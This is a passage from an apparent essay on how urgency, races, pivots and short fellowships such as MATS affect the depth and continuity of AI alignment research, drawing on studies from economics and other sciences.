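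Salamon's argument applies more to some agendas than to others. If a team knows how to build a monitor and has three months to finish it before a model's release, a hard push might be worth the exhaustion. A theorist looking for the right definition of agency doesn't yet know what steps to take, and needs the broad reading and idle curiosity that people drop first when they feel rushed. Several people had told Salamon that they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of effective altruism or AI safety work, and she guessed that this usually harmed their long-term usefulness.

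She also described how urgency can help, including by increasing exploration. A brush with death sometimes makes people newly aware of what matters to them, and she suspected that some are drawn to AI risk in the hope of a similar wake-up call. At its best, such a wake-up call might help them cut through habits, false obligations and complacency. They might find courage, face small conflicts, and "[attempt] research that might yield fresh insights instead of research that feels predictable." Rob Wiblin's appeal to staff at AI companies to reconsider their current projects relies on a wake-up call of this kind.

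Salamon suggested that the two responses could be told apart by how people live. After a real wake-up call, people are unusually willing to question comfortable assumptions, and they still exercise and study. People who are borrowing say they have no time for textbooks and seem too tired to take an interest in anything new. She was not confident in this account, which she based on acquaintances rather than a survey. But it fits the workplace findings reasonably well, since Yu and Wang also found that pressure could lead to burnout or to people redesigning their work.

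One reader of the post described a different temptation, the pull of situations where "all the moves are forced moves". In a fire, people feel no awkwardness or doubt, because they do whatever will put it out and don't have to take responsibility for harder trade-offs. The reader also realised that calling something an emergency is an effective way to get other people's time, and concluded that real emergencies were rarer than they had seemed.

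This could lead a researcher to switch agendas when she shouldn't. If she is working on a half-formed theory, she has no obvious next step and must decide again every week what is worth trying. Joining a monitoring team with a release date would relieve her of that. If the relief is a large part of the attraction, she should discount it, because it won't make the monitors any more useful. But this is one person's account, and an emergency could just as easily make other people stick with what they already know.

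### Whether pressure explains churn

Most of the experiments suggest that people explore less under pressure. Players with fewer choices left have less reason to investigate unfamiliar options, and players with less time per choice repeat themselves more. If alignment researchers responded in the same way, a short deadline would lead to fewer new agendas and fewer pivots, rather than to churn between agendas. The field might then become too narrow, with many people persisting in whatever they were doing when they became alarmed.

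Behaviour in these games may not predict behaviour outside them. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (2025) found that people's exploration could be measured across several slot-machine tasks, but that it was not linked to their self-reported personality or mental health. Such tasks may also fail to predict how people manage their careers. The deadlines also differ. Players see a clock or a count of the remaining rounds, and it always runs out on time. A researcher who believes that AI will probably arrive by 2030 has no clock, can put the thought aside for weeks, and may have to revise the date next month.

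Shortage could still produce churn by making people face a decision more often, an effect tho Pesch and colleagues identified. In the blueberry game, players with small budgets were less likely than others to borrow each time they had the option. But they borrowed on about 31% of levels, compared with 2% for the others, because they had the option much more often.

Suppose a researcher with a long timeline reviews her choice of agenda once a year and has a 20% chance of leaving it each time. When her timeline shortens, she starts reviewing it after every major forecast, four times a year. The pressure also makes her more cautious, so she now has only a 10% chance of leaving at each review. Her chance of leaving within a year still rises from 20% to 34%. She is half as likely to leave at each review, but an observer who saw only her moves would conclude that the deadline had made her impulsive.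 She could return to roughly her old rate by reviewing her agenda twice a year, which would give her a 19% chance of leaving.

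## What happened when other sciences hurried or changed direction

Economists have used records from other sciences to study how hurrying or changing direction affects research over several years. In these records, some scientists had longer to work than others, raced against rivals, or moved to an urgent new topic. In most of the studies, the scientists were not randomly assigned to these conditions, so the main worry is usually that the groups differed in some other way.

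### Longer funding and more tolerance of failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life science research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for five years at a time, usually renews them at least once, and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder in the United States, has shorter review cycles and asks for more specific plans.

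The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s. It compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, weighted so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments. The HHMI scientists went on to publish about 39% more papers than the prize winners, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

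The main weakness of this evidence is that HHMI may simply have picked rising stars. The extra failures are some evidence against this, since a rising star should fail less often. But HHMI's scientists also wrote more papers overall. They had 1.35 times as many flops as the prize winners from 1.39 times as many papers, which suggests that each paper was about as likely to flop, while being roughly 40% more likely to be a big hit. Nintil's *hhmi and nih* suggests that an effect this large is too good to be true, and that a programme for a narrow elite probably wouldn't work as well for everyone else.

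The appointments also brought prestige and freedom, so the study can't isolate the effect of having more time. HHMI's scientists moved into new lines of research more than the comparison group did, which gives no support to the idea that long horizons keep people on one agenda. Bandit theory would predict this movement for people with more time to use what they learn.

Alignment funders can copy only part of this. They can replace yearly reviews with five-year appointments, but they can't postpone transformative AI. A researcher with a secure five-year salary and a three-year timeline still has a reason to prefer work that produces results within three years. The finding therefore mainly supports not adding a short grant cycle to the deadline she already expects.

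### Races to publish

A scientist racing to publish faces something closer to an AI deadline, because she doesn't know when a rival will finish. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) modelled her choice of when to publish. Working longer improves her result but gives rivals more time to publish first. Important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work most.

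Hill and Stein tested this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The archive suits the question unusually well because every structure has objective quality scores, such as how much fine detail the data can resolve. They used facts available before a project began, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They called this prediction the structure's potential, and compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

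High-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists completed them two and a half months faster and to a lower standard. However, the quality might be lower because important proteins are harder to work on, which Hill and Stein treat as the main threat to their conclusion. Controlling for protein size reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so they also made several other comparisons.

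| Comparison | Difference in speed | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| High- and low-potential structures from ordinary labs | 2.5 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the pattern among structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and non-human proteins | About 2 months faster | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Structures that did and did not turn out to be in a race | About 5 months faster | 0.02 standard deviations lower, too small to distinguish from zero |
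| Survey of structural biologists told to imagine a rival, or no rival | 6 months faster | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

The second row is probably the most informative. Structural-genomics groups receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins, and only 19% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with 83% for ordinary labs. They have less reason to fear a rival. The quality of their work fell less on important proteins than that of ordinary labs, which suggests that the difficulty of those proteins doesn't fully explain the drop. They also spent slightly longer on important proteins, while ordinary labs spent less time on them. Subtracting their drop in quality from the original 0.7 standard deviations leaves 0.4, which Hill and Stein consider a conservative estimate of the effect of competition.

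The fourth row gives Hill and Stein's argument little support, because structures that were actually in a race were finished sooner but were hardly any worse. They reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, while the archive records only the rivals who actually appeared, so this noisy measure would hide much of the effect. That is plausible, but it means the case for lower quality rests on the indirect comparisons.

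The survey randomly assigned scientists to imagine either that another team was almost certainly working on a similar project or that they had no rival. Biologists who imagined a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who imagined none. They also planned slightly fewer checks, with a larger drop of 5–10% for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. Hill and Stein found much the same in other fields, from ecology to optics. But fewer than one in ten of the scientists they contacted completed the survey, and people may not do what they say they would.

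Scientists can sometimes save time without doing less careful work. At every level of potential, structural-genomics groups deposited their results sooner than ordinary labs, by more than a year on average, largely because they seldom wrote a paper first. An alignment team with a close deadline could likewise share its code and data before writing anything up, while keeping its checks.

Losing a race is also less serious than missing an AI deadline. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who came second received 21% fewer citations. In the survey, the chance of a rival rose by at least 80 percentage points between the two versions. If both teams are equally likely to win, that raises the chance of losing by 40 points and reduces expected citations by about 8%. Scientists still planned to cut their time by a third. This isn't necessarily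 an overreaction, because they care about more than citations and working faster improves their odds of winning. But someone who expects unfinished work to be worthless after transformative AI arrives has a much stronger reason to hurry than they did.

### When someone can repair rushed work

Hurrying did less lasting harm when other scientists could easily improve the result. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with the ornithologist Charles Sibley's 1960 survey of bird eggs, which covered more than 700 species. If fear of a rival had made Sibley publish a year earlier with half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

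Suppose a biologist could produce a good protein structure in a year but rushes out a poor one in six months. Anyone who wants the good one usually has to grow a new crystal and spend the full year, so the field takes 18 months to get what it could have had in 12. Later teams eventually closed about three quarters of the quality gap caused by racing. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

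This is the carry-over problem from the earlier restart example, except that someone else is starting again. A rushed monitor for AI coding agents may resemble the egg survey, because another team can add the behaviours it misses. A theory built on a badly chosen definition is more like the crystal, because later researchers may have to start from the beginning, and on a short timeline they may not have time to do so.

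How good a result needs to be also depends on its use. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug requires a better one. About 35% of the structures from ordinary labs missed a proposed standard for drug design on resolution alone. Similarly, a crude interpretability method might help researchers decide where to look for deception without being reliable enough to show that a model is safe.

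Hill and Stein would expect their results to hold in other fields under three conditions: scientists agree on which projects are promising, losing the race hurts, and quality comes from steady effort more than from sudden breakthroughs. Alignment clearly meets the second condition if transformative AI is treated as the rival. It meets the others only in part, since alignment researchers disagree about which agendas are promising and some agendas depend on an insight that may never come. Alignment also has no equivalent of the archive's quality scores, which let biologists see which structures needed repair, so a hurried alignment result might look as good as a careful one.

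### Projects that take too long to pay off

Short horizons can also affect which projects people choose. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this with cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). To show that a drug prolongs life, a company has to wait for some patients to die. This happens sooner in trials of late-stage cancer than in those of early-stage cancer or prevention.

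A longer trial leaves a company less time to sell its drug under patent. In one pair of prostate cancer trials that the paper describes, the trial for advanced disease took three years and the one for localised disease took 18. If each company had filed a 20-year patent at the start, the first would have had 17 years of protection left and the second only two. In Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*, Heidi Williams said drugs that take less time to complete receive more investment.

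The difference in investment could have causes other than trial length. Late-stage patients may be more willing to try a new drug, or there may have been more promising treatments for them. Budish and colleagues therefore also compared privately and publicly funded trials, and found that long trials deterred companies more than public funders. This is what we would expect if trial length matters mainly because of profit, since public funders don't need to recover their costs before a patent expires. The researchers also looked at blood cancers, where regulators often accept earlier signs of success, such as blood counts, instead of waiting for survival data. Private investment there was less skewed towards patients with little time to live.

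They roughly estimate that the bias against long trials caused the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year. This number depends on strong assumptions about what the missing research would have discovered, so it is much less certain than the direction of the bias.

The comparison with alignment is limited because a patent is only a legal deadline. A prevention drug would still have helped patients after its patent expired, even if its maker no longer made much money from it. But if transformative AI arrives before a theory of agency is finished, the theory may be too late to help. So an alignment researcher who avoids long projects is not necessarily repeating the drug companies' mistake, though she is if her real deadline is a grant renewal or a conference.

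The blood cancer result suggests that she could also look for an early sign that her long agenda is working, so that she and her funders don't have to wait until the end to learn whether it was worthwhile. But regulators had evidence that blood counts were related to survival. Alignment researchers have few intermediate measures that anyone has checked this way, and a bad one could reward work that only looks like progress.

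### Too many people in the same area

A topic can also become crowded even if everyone is right about its importance. In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), the economists Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani argued that competition sends too many researchers to the most valuable problems, because each newcomer considers the reward she might win but not how much her arrival reduces everyone else's chance of winning it.

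A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much value a field can lose when researchers compete for credit. Ten researchers can choose between a problem worth 100 and another worth 40. Each has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem she picks, and people who work on the same problem have equal chances of getting the credit. If all ten choose the larger problem, each can expect a reward of about 8.9. A researcher who moved alone to the smaller problem could expect only 8, so nobody moves. But the tenth person adds just 2.7 to the expected value of work on the larger problem, and would add 8 on the smaller one. The field would do best with seven people on the larger problem and three on the smaller one, which would raise the total expected value by about 10%.

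This argument is theoretical, and it holds even if nobody misjudges anything. It describes alignment imperfectly because it assumes people work for credit. A researcher who cares only about reducing risk would see that a tenth person adds little to the larger problem and would choose the smaller one. Alignment researchers presumably have both motives, and they also need jobs and citations. If a frightening forecast makes one agenda look more valuable to all of them, some crowding is likely.

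### The pivot penalty

Ryan Hill and a larger group also studied what happens when scientists change topic. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) measured how far each new paper was from its authors' recent work by comparing the journals it cited with those they had cited before. According to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015.

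The further scientists moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers had. About 7% of the papers closest to a scientist's earlier work were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with only about 2% of those furthest from it. This gap appeared at every career stage and in almost every field, and it has grown over time.

Scientists whose research is going badly have more reason to change topic, and they might have done equally badly if they had stayed. Hill and colleagues tried to deal with this by looking at events the scientists had not chosen, such as the retraction of research they had built on. The penalty for changing topic remained, so struggling scientists are unlikely to account for all of it.

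A second difficulty is that citation counts may be biased. Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion piece by a scientist who had himself worked outside his field, regards the penalty as a sign of bias against outsiders. If he is right, some work by researchers who changed direction may be better than its citation count suggests. An alignment researcher should still take such bias seriously, because a monitor that nobody trusts won't be used, however good it is. But the bias would be a reason to find a well-known collaborator rather than to stay on her old agenda.

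*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline are less likely to get in, even though they have hardly any reputation or professional network to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, which fits Undark's view that outsiders have trouble being taken seriously.

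Bias doesn't explain how the admitted applicants did, though. If admissions committees held these applicants to a higher standard, those who got in should have done unusually well. Instead, they were less likely to graduate and no more likely than others to produce exceptional research. Those who enrolled may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that lack of training is part of the problem. It also gives reason to doubt that changing direction early in a career has almost no drawbacks.

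Most moves between alignment agendas are much shorter than a move from physics to biology, so these penalties are probably larger than an alignment researcher should expect. A researcher who goes from reading a model's internals to building detectors that use them may hardly have pivoted. The most useful finding for alignment researchers is that the penalty grows with distance. If two urgent agendas look equally valuable, that is a reason to join the one that uses more of what the researcher already knows. Citation figures can't be used directly in the switching rule, since a paper with a third of the chance of becoming a hit is not necessarily worth a third as much.

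### Scientists who turned to COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest parallel to alignment researchers changing agendas in response to an urgent threat. In 2020, scientists from many fields began working on the virus at the same time, and most had not planned to leave their previous work.

Scientists had good career reasons to switch to COVID-19 research. Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research*, compared biomedical topics closely related to COVID-19 with other biomedical topics, before and after the pandemic began. Papers on the related topics became much more likely to appear in high-impact journals. This comparison assumes that the two sets of topics would otherwise have followed similar trends, and it can't show whether the papers were better or editors were simply more interested. Either way, a scientist could improve her chances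 of publishing in these journals by changing topic, without doing better work.

COVID-19 papers got extra attention because of their topic, so comparing them with other papers would make the pivots look too successful. Hill and colleagues also compared COVID-19 papers with each other. Papers by scientists whose earlier work was further from the topic had less impact than papers by those who already worked close to it. This pivot penalty persisted in an emergency, although pivoting may still have been worthwhile. In April 2020, a mediocre paper on how the virus spreads could have been more useful than an excellent one on something else, and journal impact is a poor measure of that usefulness.

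Nature's editors were much more positive. In an editorial about the pivot penalty (abstract in Earth Notes' *General Bibliography*), they wrote that the pandemic had shown the value of changing direction and that this should be celebrated. The best evidence for their view is what the redirected research achieved. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. A volunteer received the first dose of Moderna's vaccine in March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine in December.

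But those teams could move quickly because other people had already done much of the serial work. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 how to modify messenger RNA so it would not provoke a harmful immune reaction. By 2017, researchers studying MERS, another coronavirus, had found how to hold its spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. The Oxford team behind AstraZeneca's vaccine used a carrier virus it had already tried in a MERS vaccine. If all these people had left in 2010 for work with quicker results, the vaccine teams could not have made up the missing years in a few months in 2020, however urgently they worked.

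Like Ord's examples of slow work, though, these are the projects that turned out to matter. Many other long projects in biology contributed nothing to the pandemic response, and few people in 2010 could have picked the ones that would help.

Treatments depended on earlier work too. Doctors had already used the steroid dexamethasone for decades when RECOVERY, a large British trial, began enrolling patients in March 2020. By June, the trial had shown that the drug reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Its organisers had changed direction quickly, but they were experts in clinical trials who used established methods to test an existing drug.

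During the trials of AstraZeneca's vaccine, some volunteers accidentally received half a dose. Hill and Stein think extreme time pressure was the likely cause. The error made some scientists less confident in the results, and correcting it properly would have meant recruiting new volunteers and starting again.

The pandemic may make urgent pivots in alignment research look safer than they are. There was no date after which a vaccine would have been useless, so a team that finished six months late could still save many lives. Researchers also knew that the virus existed and what success would look like. RECOVERY's organisers could count how many patients died within 28 days, and this showed them that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors had hoped would help, did not. An alignment team that switches just as quickly has no comparable way to find out which of its methods work.

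The researcher who left her theory for a monitoring team also differs from the vaccine scientists, who changed their target but kept most of their methods. She could bring only her software for handling activations, so she most closely resembles the scientists who moved far from their previous research to work on COVID-19. To respond to an emergency as the vaccine teams did, she would look for an urgent problem that her half-written theory could already help solve.

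## Short fellowships and the depth of research lines

An alignment researcher may drop a project after three months because her fellowship has ended, whatever she believes about AI timelines. This could affect many people, since *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. If most of them start lines of work that nobody continues, fellowships could cause churn even if forecasts never changed.

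### From application to extension

MATS, a nonprofit that has run fellowships since late 2021, is a typical example. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, applicants first choose broad tracks, such as theory or empirical research. Those who advance apply to streams, in which one or more mentors lead projects on their own agenda, and may also have to pass interviews, coding tests or work tests.

Mentors decide how much choice a fellow has over her topic. Several set the direction themselves, while others offer a short list or invite proposals. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying them out before stating their preferences. In the second week, each fellow joins a project under the mentor who pitched it.

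A fellow works full-time on a research project and meets her mentor for at least an hour a week. Fellows usually submit a research plan midway through and present their work at a closing symposium. Those who want to continue can apply for a funded extension. MATS bases these decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the programme's two milestones, which in the past have been the plan and a poster (MATS, 2026).

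Other programmes vary this format. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, people from outside the company work with its researchers. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. LASR Labs puts people in teams of three or four, who take a question through to a submitted paper. When advertising an earlier LASR round, Robertson (2024) mentioned that some alumni had kept working with their supervisors. Pivotal runs a shorter programme in London, and MATS has announced a Residency for experienced researchers.

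| Programme | Main phase | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks in summer 2026, 10 weeks in autumn 2026 | 6–12 month extension |
| MATS Residency, from early 2027 | 6–24 months | 4–8 weeks of help with the next move |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2026 | 4 months | Possible extension |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months, at 5–20 hours a week | Possible extension |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | Informal work with a supervisor, for some earlier alumni |
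| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | Extension of up to 6 months |

About 75% of MATS fellows continue into the extension, so the main phase alone understates how long most of them stay. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. This is roughly what one would expect if each extension lasted six months, since fellows would then average 12 weeks in the main phase and, counting those who don't extend, 19.5 weeks in the extension.

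### What fits into three months

An example with invented numbers shows why the extension matters so much. Suppose a fellow has 13 weeks. She spends one week choosing a topic, three learning the code and the literature, and the last two writing a paper and preparing her presentation, which leaves seven weeks for research. If a round of experiments takes three weeks, she can complete two rounds, so she has one chance to correct a mistake in her first design. In a ten-week programme, she would have four weeks for research and could complete only one round.

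In seven weeks, a fellow can test an existing monitor on a new model, build a small dataset of deceptive answers, or check whether a published result holds up. That isn't enough time if the first experiment shows that the fellow needs a new method, or if they have to find the right definition before running any experiment.

A six-month extension would add 24 weeks of research, even if she spent another two weeks writing. The project would be three times as long but contain more than four times as much research, because she would learn the code and the literature only once. A part-time fellow working 10 hours a week does little more than three full-time weeks of work in 13 weeks, so she needs a mentor who can give her a narrow task and working code.

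Three months may be too short for theoretical research. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* is a mentor's account of a three-month programme in agent foundations. Its four fellows wrote four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results and two with ideas they had not yet formalised, but no papers. The mentor found that it took about three months to bring people up to speed, as it had in an earlier project, and extended the fellowship by four months. The mentor thought that programmes that produced papers in three months mostly ran projects in which people could train a small model and analyse the results.

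This evidence is weaker than it appears because the fellows worked part-time. The mentor had paid for about 1,000 hours in total, or roughly six full-time weeks each. The mentor also partly blamed their own lack of skill, and could think of researchers who had produced similar results in three months.

PIBBSS, another fellowship, had a better experience with theory. Magdalena Wache, one of its 2024 fellows, formalised a way of describing causality between levels of abstraction and quickly brought the work to a polished state. PIBBSS praised her especially for making complex concepts more accessible. Dovetail's mentor listed a paper on these models among the group's shared readings, so such work can be useful to people elsewhere. But three months is probably better suited to clarifying an existing theory than to inventing one.

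### What the outcome figures show

Outsiders can't easily check the many figures that programmes publish about their alumni. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had compared its fellows with similar people who did not take part.

| Group | Result | Collected by | Response rate |
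|---|---|---|---|
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | About 75% published a paper, a post or code | MATS | 16 of 36 in one survey, 18 of 36 in another |
| The same group, about five months later | 61% worked full-time on AI safety, 17% had no job | MATS | 18 of 36 |
| MATS alumni, around 2024, via Thomas-Walters and a MATS reply to her | 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS | MATS | 46% |
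| All MATS alumni, early 2026 | About 80% work in AI safety or security | MATS | Not given |
| Anthropic fellows since early 2025 | Over 65% published, and over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic | Anthropic | Not given |
| LASR Labs alumni | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security | LASR Labs | Not given |
| LASR Labs teams in 2023, via Robertson | 4 of 5 had a paper accepted | LASR Labs | Not a survey |

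The 61% in the second row is 11 of the 18 people who replied. Another 18 didn't reply, so the true figure could be anywhere from 31%, if none of them stayed in AI safety, to 81%, if all of them did. The publication record is also unclear. MATS reports in one place that 57% of the whole group published a peer-reviewed paper, and in another that 57% of those who had published something got it into a conference. On the second reading, only about 43% of the group had a conference paper.

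Anthropic's hiring figure is probably the most reliable, because a company knows whom it employs. An earlier Anthropic job posting reported higher figures, with over 80% of fellows having produced papers and over 40% having received a full-time offer. The difference doesn't show that results have got worse, because producing a paper is easier than publishing one and not everyone accepts an offer.

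Five months is also a short time to judge a career. MATS found no clear case of anyone in the 2024 extension joining a frontier AI company as planned. Sara Price, one of the fellows it quoted, has since joined Anthropic and is on its list of potential mentors.

None of this shows what effect the programmes had. In the MATS alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway.

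### Whether anyone carries on the work

The outcome figures also don't show whether fellows stayed with the same line of research. A fellow who studied interpretability for three months and then took a job testing models for dangerous capabilities would count as a success in every survey above. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

There are only impressions of whether fellows want to keep working on the same agenda. In a discussion of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, Neel Nanda, a mentor who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote that it was "often but not always true" that fellows wanted to stay in the field they had worked on. MATS staff had the impression that fellows would prefer to continue their current agenda. But when MATS surveyed its 2024 extension fellows, most were uncertain about their career direction, including which agendas were most promising.

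A line of research can also continue after the fellow leaves, if someone else picks it up. In 2024, new MATS fellows began extending a previous fellow's research without knowing or being in contact with that person. MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks, which would be about half of a fellow's research time in the illustration above. It thought its research managers could make such introductions for projects they had managed, but would find it difficult across whole cohorts.

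Measuring continuation need not take much work. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one, and checking 18 months later whether they work full-time on AI safety and what they have published. Most of that information is public. Evaluators could also record whether a fellow's latest paper builds on her fellowship project, and whether other people's papers build on it.

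An average could still miss the few participants who have the most impact. A commenter from the training programme ML4Good thought that its three best participants often had more impact than the other 12 combined, and comparing applicants near the admission threshold would not measure the impact of those three. Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus believes that MATS probably brought forward his group's agenda, developmental interpretability, by more than a year. If a few fellows start agendas that last for years, the field could gain depth even though most projects end with the fellowship.

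### Pressure to finish something

Fellows have to show results by a fixed date, which is the strongest reason to worry about depth. SPAR requires a midterm and a final report because it wants mentors and mentees to have "legible outputs", according to *Mentor*, a listing for the programme. LASR Labs advertises itself as "built for research output". MATS recommended in its 2024 retrospective that fellows set milestones and fit their projects to conference deadlines.

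Those deadlines can fall well before a fellowship ends. The 2024 extension began on 1 April and ran for about 16 weeks, but papers for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, were due on 22 May. A fellow who wanted to submit had about seven weeks to prepare a paper. If her experiment failed in the fifth week, she could look for a smaller result to publish or miss the conference.

The extension can add to the pressure, since a fellow has to earn it with what she produced in the first three months. If her question takes a long time to answer, she may have little to show by then. But most fellows who apply for an extension get one. MATS has recently accepted about 80% of applicants, up from 72% of 50 in spring 2024, and Pivotal accepted about 90% in its last cohort. Fellows with slow questions may still be overrepresented among those rejected.

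Fellows may also need the extension to produce anything publishable, even an ordinary empirical paper. Most of those in the 2024 extension felt they had just begun to build momentum after the ten-week main phase and were still far from strong results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that others could judge.

Having to finish something has advantages. A successor can use a completed paper or a working codebase more easily than an unfinished theory. Dovetail's mentor thinks the AI safety community is mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues, and is open to the idea that aiming for papers would lead to more results. A good mentor could also ask for a finished piece of a long agenda, such as one lemma or one negative result, instead of a self-contained project.

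### Testing people and keeping an agenda going

Short projects let a field try out people whose ability is hard to judge in advance. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, made early on and again in retrospect. The average hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. The researcher had initially rated the two who did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

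A trial also costs much less than a long appointment. In autumn 2026, MATS gave each fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. Excluding housing, travel and staff, that comes to about $30,000 for ten weeks or $156,000 for a year. A funder could therefore try five people for the price of supporting one for a year, then keep funding the best. The life scientists who did bolder work on five-year appointments had already proved themselves, which most fellows haven't.

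Mentors can keep an agenda going while the fellows change. SPAR invites mentors to use its mentees to "advance your research agenda". The Alignment Research Center took MATS fellows in both summer and autumn 2026. Most of its fellows work on several projects during their stay, but all the projects serve the centre's approach to explaining neural networks, so fellows can move between them without switching agendas. Dovetail's founder wants the group to be defined by an agenda rather than by particular members.

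Dovetail's four fellows each chose a different project, so they collaborated less and their mentor struggled to follow all the projects. The mentor later thought that some fellows would have been just as happy on a shared project.

Successive cohorts are also a slow way to do serial research. Suppose one stage of a theory needs two years of uninterrupted work, and each fellow has seven weeks of research time, as in the illustration. With one fellow per cohort and three cohorts a year, the stage would take 15 fellows and almost five years, even if every fellow left perfect notes. If each stayed for a six-month extension, four fellows working one after another could finish it in about two and a half years. Mentors who continue the research between cohorts can shorten this. Parallel work, such as testing monitors, is slowed much less.

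### Why fellowships are short

The three-month format predates the current concern about short AI timelines. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that he was one of five participants in the MATS pilot. They did two-month research projects after a six-week first phase. MATS says its work began in late 2021, when most forecasts put AGI much further away than they do now.

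Several more ordinary reasons explain the format better:

- **University calendars.** Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organised SPAR in its early days, and it held separate application rounds for students on semesters and on quarters. Many programmes still run from June to August.
- **Visas.** In 2024, MATS noted that the United States typically limited foreign visitors to three months at a time, while independent researchers could get a visa for up to six months in Britain.
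- **Recruitment.** Anthropic's fellowship is partly a way to find staff, and LASR Labs looks for people who want to join a technical safety team within a year. MATS moved to three fellowships a year to expand its capacity.
- **Money.** Fellows in the 2024 MATS extension had to secure independent funding, usually from one of two grantmakers. Dovetail's founder had a single grant of $60,000 and would like to hire people for at least a year.

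Fellowships have not consistently become shorter as forecasts moved closer, as they should have if short timelines determined their length. Anthropic's went from six months in the 2025 pilot to four now. But MATS used to offer extensions of about four months, according to its *Program Overview*, and now offers extensions of 6 to 12 months. It opened applications for the Residency in August 2026, explaining that foundational problems often require "years of sustained, concentrated effort".

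The Residency will take at most 30 people a year, compared with 120 fellows in MATS's Summer 2026 programme alone. One of its three tracks gives researchers two years to develop an independent agenda. Another supports people founding new agendas or organisations, and MATS tells applicants who want to extend an existing agenda that this track is not for them. So even a programme with time for deep work may do little to advance agendas that earlier fellows left unfinished.

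Short timelines have had a clearer effect on how programmes evaluate themselves. When commenters on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested that MATS admit some fellows at random and compare them with those who missed out, Kidd objected that "we are racing against time" and that every cohort counts. He added that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Those are fair objections to a randomised trial, but as Thomas-Walters replied, MATS could study past applicants without randomising anyone or weakening a cohort. It could also check how many past projects anyone continued.

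## What alignment groups said and did when they changed course

Established research groups have to decide for themselves when to drop an agenda, whereas fellowships end on a fixed date. Several groups have published their reasons, so we can check whether they cited short timelines.

A group may mention timelines when it changes course even if they didn't influence its decision. A better test of their influence is whether the group would have made the same change if it had expected transformative AI decades later.

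### Research that was moving too slowly

MIRI has changed direction repeatedly, as its January 2024 strategy update recounts (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It built up communities interested in existential risk from about 2006, made agent foundations its focus in 2013, and began a more engineering-heavy set of projects in 2017. It gave those projects up as its main effort in 2020 and turned to policy in 2023.

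MIRI changed course six times, at intervals of roughly three to seven years. It did so about as often in the early 2000s, when few people expected AGI soon, as in the early 2020s, so short timelines can't fully explain the changes.

Short timelines played a part in MIRI's change of course in 2020. Its 2017 projects had looked for new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the standard way of training neural networks. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. He argued that if a group faces a deadline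 and its work is slow enough, it does better to give up and start something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems.

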